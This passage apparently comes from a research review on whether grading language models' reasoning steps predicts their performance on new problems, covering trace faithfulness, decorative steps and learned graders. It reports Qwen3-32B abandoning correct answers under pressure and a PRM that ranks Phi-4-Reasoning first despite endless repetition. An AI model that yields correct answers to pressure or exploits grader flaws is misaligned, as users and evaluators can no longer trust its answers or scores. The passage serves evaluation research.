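Accuracy best predicts accuracy, the unfiltered reasoning score best predicts reasoning scores, and FRS is the weakest predictor of both. With only nine models, several of them closely related, the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The six benchmarks also aren't strictly unfamiliar, since all are public and well known. The paper doesn't test whether FRS improves predictions once accuracy is known, and nine models would be too few to find out.

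Some systems generate several solutions and return the one the model is most confident in, which helps only if the solutions it is more confident in are better. FRS, unlike accuracy, predicted whether a model's most confident solutions had better reasoning than randomly chosen ones, with a correlation of 0.49, or 0.37 when a judge from another company marked the results. One model, Phi-4-Reasoning, often solved a problem correctly and then repeated a phrase like "We'll produce answer" for thousands of characters. The repetition was easy to predict, so those solutions scored highly on the confidence measure, but the judge marked them down.

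Reasoning scores also gave steadier rankings when the team changed the prompt or the randomness of the output. The average rank correlation between conditions was 0.72 for reasoning scores and 0.49 for accuracy. This helps an evaluator who has to test a model under one set of conditions and use it under another, although a steady ranking can still be wrong.

Few studies directly compare how well good steps and good answers predict performance on unfamiliar problems, and some results that seem relevant don't test prediction. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) classifies each sentence of a reasoning trace by its role in an argument, such as a claim or a piece of evidence, and scores how well the roles fit together. Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, this score correlates at 0.74 with accuracy on the same benchmarks, which doesn't show whether it predicts accuracy on new ones. Part of the correlation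 may also arise because models produce both tidy arguments and right answers on easy tests. On AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same score of 0.58, although DeepSeek-R1 got 92% right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 32%.

The studies described earlier do not show whether good steps or good answers better predict performance on unfamiliar problems. Uesato and colleagues graded only the answers on their harder problems, and the science agents' low Pass^k comes from repeated attempts at the same task, not from new tasks. Training experiments give more support to step grades. In *PRIME* (2026), rewarding consistent reasoning as well as right answers raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 21.0% to 29.6%. This suggests that sound steps can help produce right answers on hard problems, but not that step grades can predict which models will do well.

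### Whether the written steps matter to the answer

A valid reasoning trace is a reason to expect success on the next problem only if the model's answer depended on that trace. Researchers test this by changing or removing steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step, stops the model there and makes it answer at once. If this barely affects the answer, the step is "decorative". Quanta Magazine reports that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect on answers to benchmark mathematics questions.

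Other teams have used this redundancy to shorten reasoning traces. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model typically switches abruptly from passing guesses to a firm answer, often within a single step and well before it stops writing. Ending the trace at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, trained models to leave out steps that contribute little, which cut the average length by as much as 62%.

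These results show that many steps are unnecessary, but every step before a model settles on its answer may still be needed. The harder problem for step grading is that readers cannot tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates a step's importance by restarting the model many times just before and just after it. In one geometry solution, two steps raise the possibility of a mistake in almost the same way. The first, at step 220, hardly changes the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the second, at step 305, raises it by 42 percentage points. A grader that reads only the text would have no reason to treat the two differently.

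The same study reports that larger models and longer thinking help mainly because the model already strongly favours an answer before the first step. If so, grading the steps misses much of what determines success on a new problem.

The trace can also be right when the answer is wrong. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressured Qwen3-32B to abandon correct answers. When the model first switched to a wrong answer, its trace still supported the correct one in about half of cases. The share was only 32% on GSM8K, probably because the last line of the arithmetic is already the answer. Grading the steps would overrate the model in these cases, because the user receives the wrong answer.

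Based on findings like these, Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University who worked on *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, proposes as a working hypothesis that reasoning models carry out "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the trace makes a useful continuation more likely but doesn't record how the model found it. In Quanta Magazine, he compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words barely matter. His laboratory had replaced correct training traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones on a formal reasoning task without lowering performance.

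That task was solving mazes, and models trained on swapped traces did well even on unfamiliar types of maze. In iGSM, their performance collapsed. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because the unfamiliar mazes had a new layout on a grid of the same size, whereas longer arithmetic problems need more calculations in sequence. A network can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to store intermediate results in the trace, and then the trace's content starts to matter. This makes the mumbling picture less convincing for long problems, though the scrambled traces show that the stored content need not be readable.

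*Measuring AI Reasoning*, by contrast, argues that the validity and faithfulness of traces should be central criteria for evaluation. It argues that accuracy alone is ambiguous because a model can reach the same right answers by searching for a solution or by remembering one. Kambhampati would accept that, but the two disagree over whether the trace can resolve the ambiguity, which it can do only if it reflects what the model did.

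Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the sceptical research more broadly. Earlier results from Apple showed reasoning models failing completely on puzzles past a certain difficulty, and Quanta Magazine quotes Bubeck as calling those results "wrong". He attributes them to a training quirk in obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. His warning against applying old failures to new systems is fair, and the mathematics that AI has produced since then supports it. But it addresses only Apple's claim about accuracy, because a newer model could solve all of those puzzles and still write traces that play little part in its answers.

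Outsiders cannot easily check this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces. For its proof on the unit distance problem in May 2026, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models. Experiments that cut or replace steps need the original trace, so researchers mostly run them on open models.

### Whether the grader still works

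If results on familiar problems don't reliably predict performance on unfamiliar ones, an evaluator can grade the solutions to the unfamiliar problems directly. A proof checker is as reliable on a new theorem as on an old one, but a learned grader may not be. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys how learned graders perform when the subject, difficulty or writing style changes.

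Process reward models trained on mathematics transfer fairly well to neighbouring subjects such as physics and chemistry, but much less well to psychology and history. Lightman and colleagues' exam test covered only mathematics and subjects close to it. Training on many subjects helps with those subjects, but Liu and colleagues doubt that adding data can solve the problem in general, because a new use may always fall outside the training data.

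The evidence on harder problems is mixed. PRMs trained on GSM8K or MATH become less accurate on problems at the level of the AIME. Yet in one experiment in the survey, PRMs trained only on easier problems helped to choose answers to harder ones, with accuracy 8% to 10% higher than majority voting. A model trained with these PRMs as the reward reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for a model that imitated solutions to the full set of problems, including the hard ones. A grader that becomes less accurate on harder problems is still worth using if it ranks solutions better than the alternative does.

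Changes in writing style can make reward models less accurate even when the subject stays the same. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered a general reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%, while translating the questions lowered it only to 70.3%. Pathak and colleagues found a more serious problem when they scored nine models with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. It ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first despite the model's endless repetition, because each repeated line was valid on its own. FRS ranked the same model eighth on those benchmarks.

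When a grader predicts success, the right score depends on which solver finishes the solution. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, found that even GPT-5 estimated the chance of success poorly when given too little information about the solver. Their own grader's prompt therefore includes the solver's size and recent success rate. If someone applies such a grader to a different model's work without updating this information, it will estimate the chance of success for the wrong solver.

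### Graders that write out their checks

Many reward models read a solution and output a number. Others write an analysis before giving a verdict. In their survey, Liu and colleagues collected comparisons from two studies in which both kinds of grader started from the same base model. The graders chose the best of several solutions, and the table shows how often the chosen answer was right. Many of the figures are approximate because Liu and colleagues read them off published charts.

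| Problems | Similar to the grader's training? | Score only | Written analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Yes | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| GSM8K | Yes | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| MATH, second study | Yes | 80% | 87% |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | 30% | 33% |
| MATH, first study | No | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | No | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Graduate-level physics | No | 64% | 73% |
| Programming | No | 62% | 66% |

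Graders that wrote out an analysis did better in every comparison. But their average gain was about 5 points on both familiar and unfamiliar problems, which shows that they are better in general, not especially good at transfer. They are also slower and use more compute, because the model has to generate a long text for each verdict.

Shan and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from extra sequential computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, so if it must output a score immediately, it can carry out only a fixed number of operations in sequence. Some judgements about a long solution need more than that, and a wider network doesn't remove the limit. Writing an analysis first removes it, because each new token lets the network build on its earlier results. Their experiments fit this explanation. Score-only graders with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had about the same error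 when estimating a solver's chance of success, while graders that reasoned first improved with size and coped better with unfamiliar problems. The result may not hold for graders that look for errors instead of estimating success.

Breadth of training matters more for graders that output only a score. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared graders trained on many subjects with graders trained only on the subject used for testing. The score-only ORM and PRM both did much worse when trained on the test subject alone. The ORM lost slightly more, perhaps because answer labels carry less information than step labels.

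A model can also grade its own work, which removes any mismatch in writing style. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models that judged their own solutions in mathematics and programming did better when they checked the process than when they checked only the outcome. As further training on right answers made the models better at solving problems, they also got better at judging whether their answers were right, but sometimes got worse at checking steps. The models that checked steps best had trained on tasks that require many rounds of tool use, where an unnoticed mistake in one round can spoil the next.
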